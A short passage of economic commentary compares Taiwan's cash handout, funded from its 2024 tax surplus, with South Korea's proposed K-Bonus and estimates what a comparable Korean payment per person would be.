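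Taiwan, which also has a large chip industry, is the most useful comparison for the K-Bonus. Its 2024 tax revenue exceeded the budget by about NT$530 billion. The opposition, which controlled the legislature, pushed through a cash payment over the cabinet's initial objections, and people began receiving it in November 2025. The payment cost about 45% of the excess. The same share of South Korea's 63.2 trillion won excess would be worth about 540,000 won per person, more than three times the amount under discussion in Seoul.
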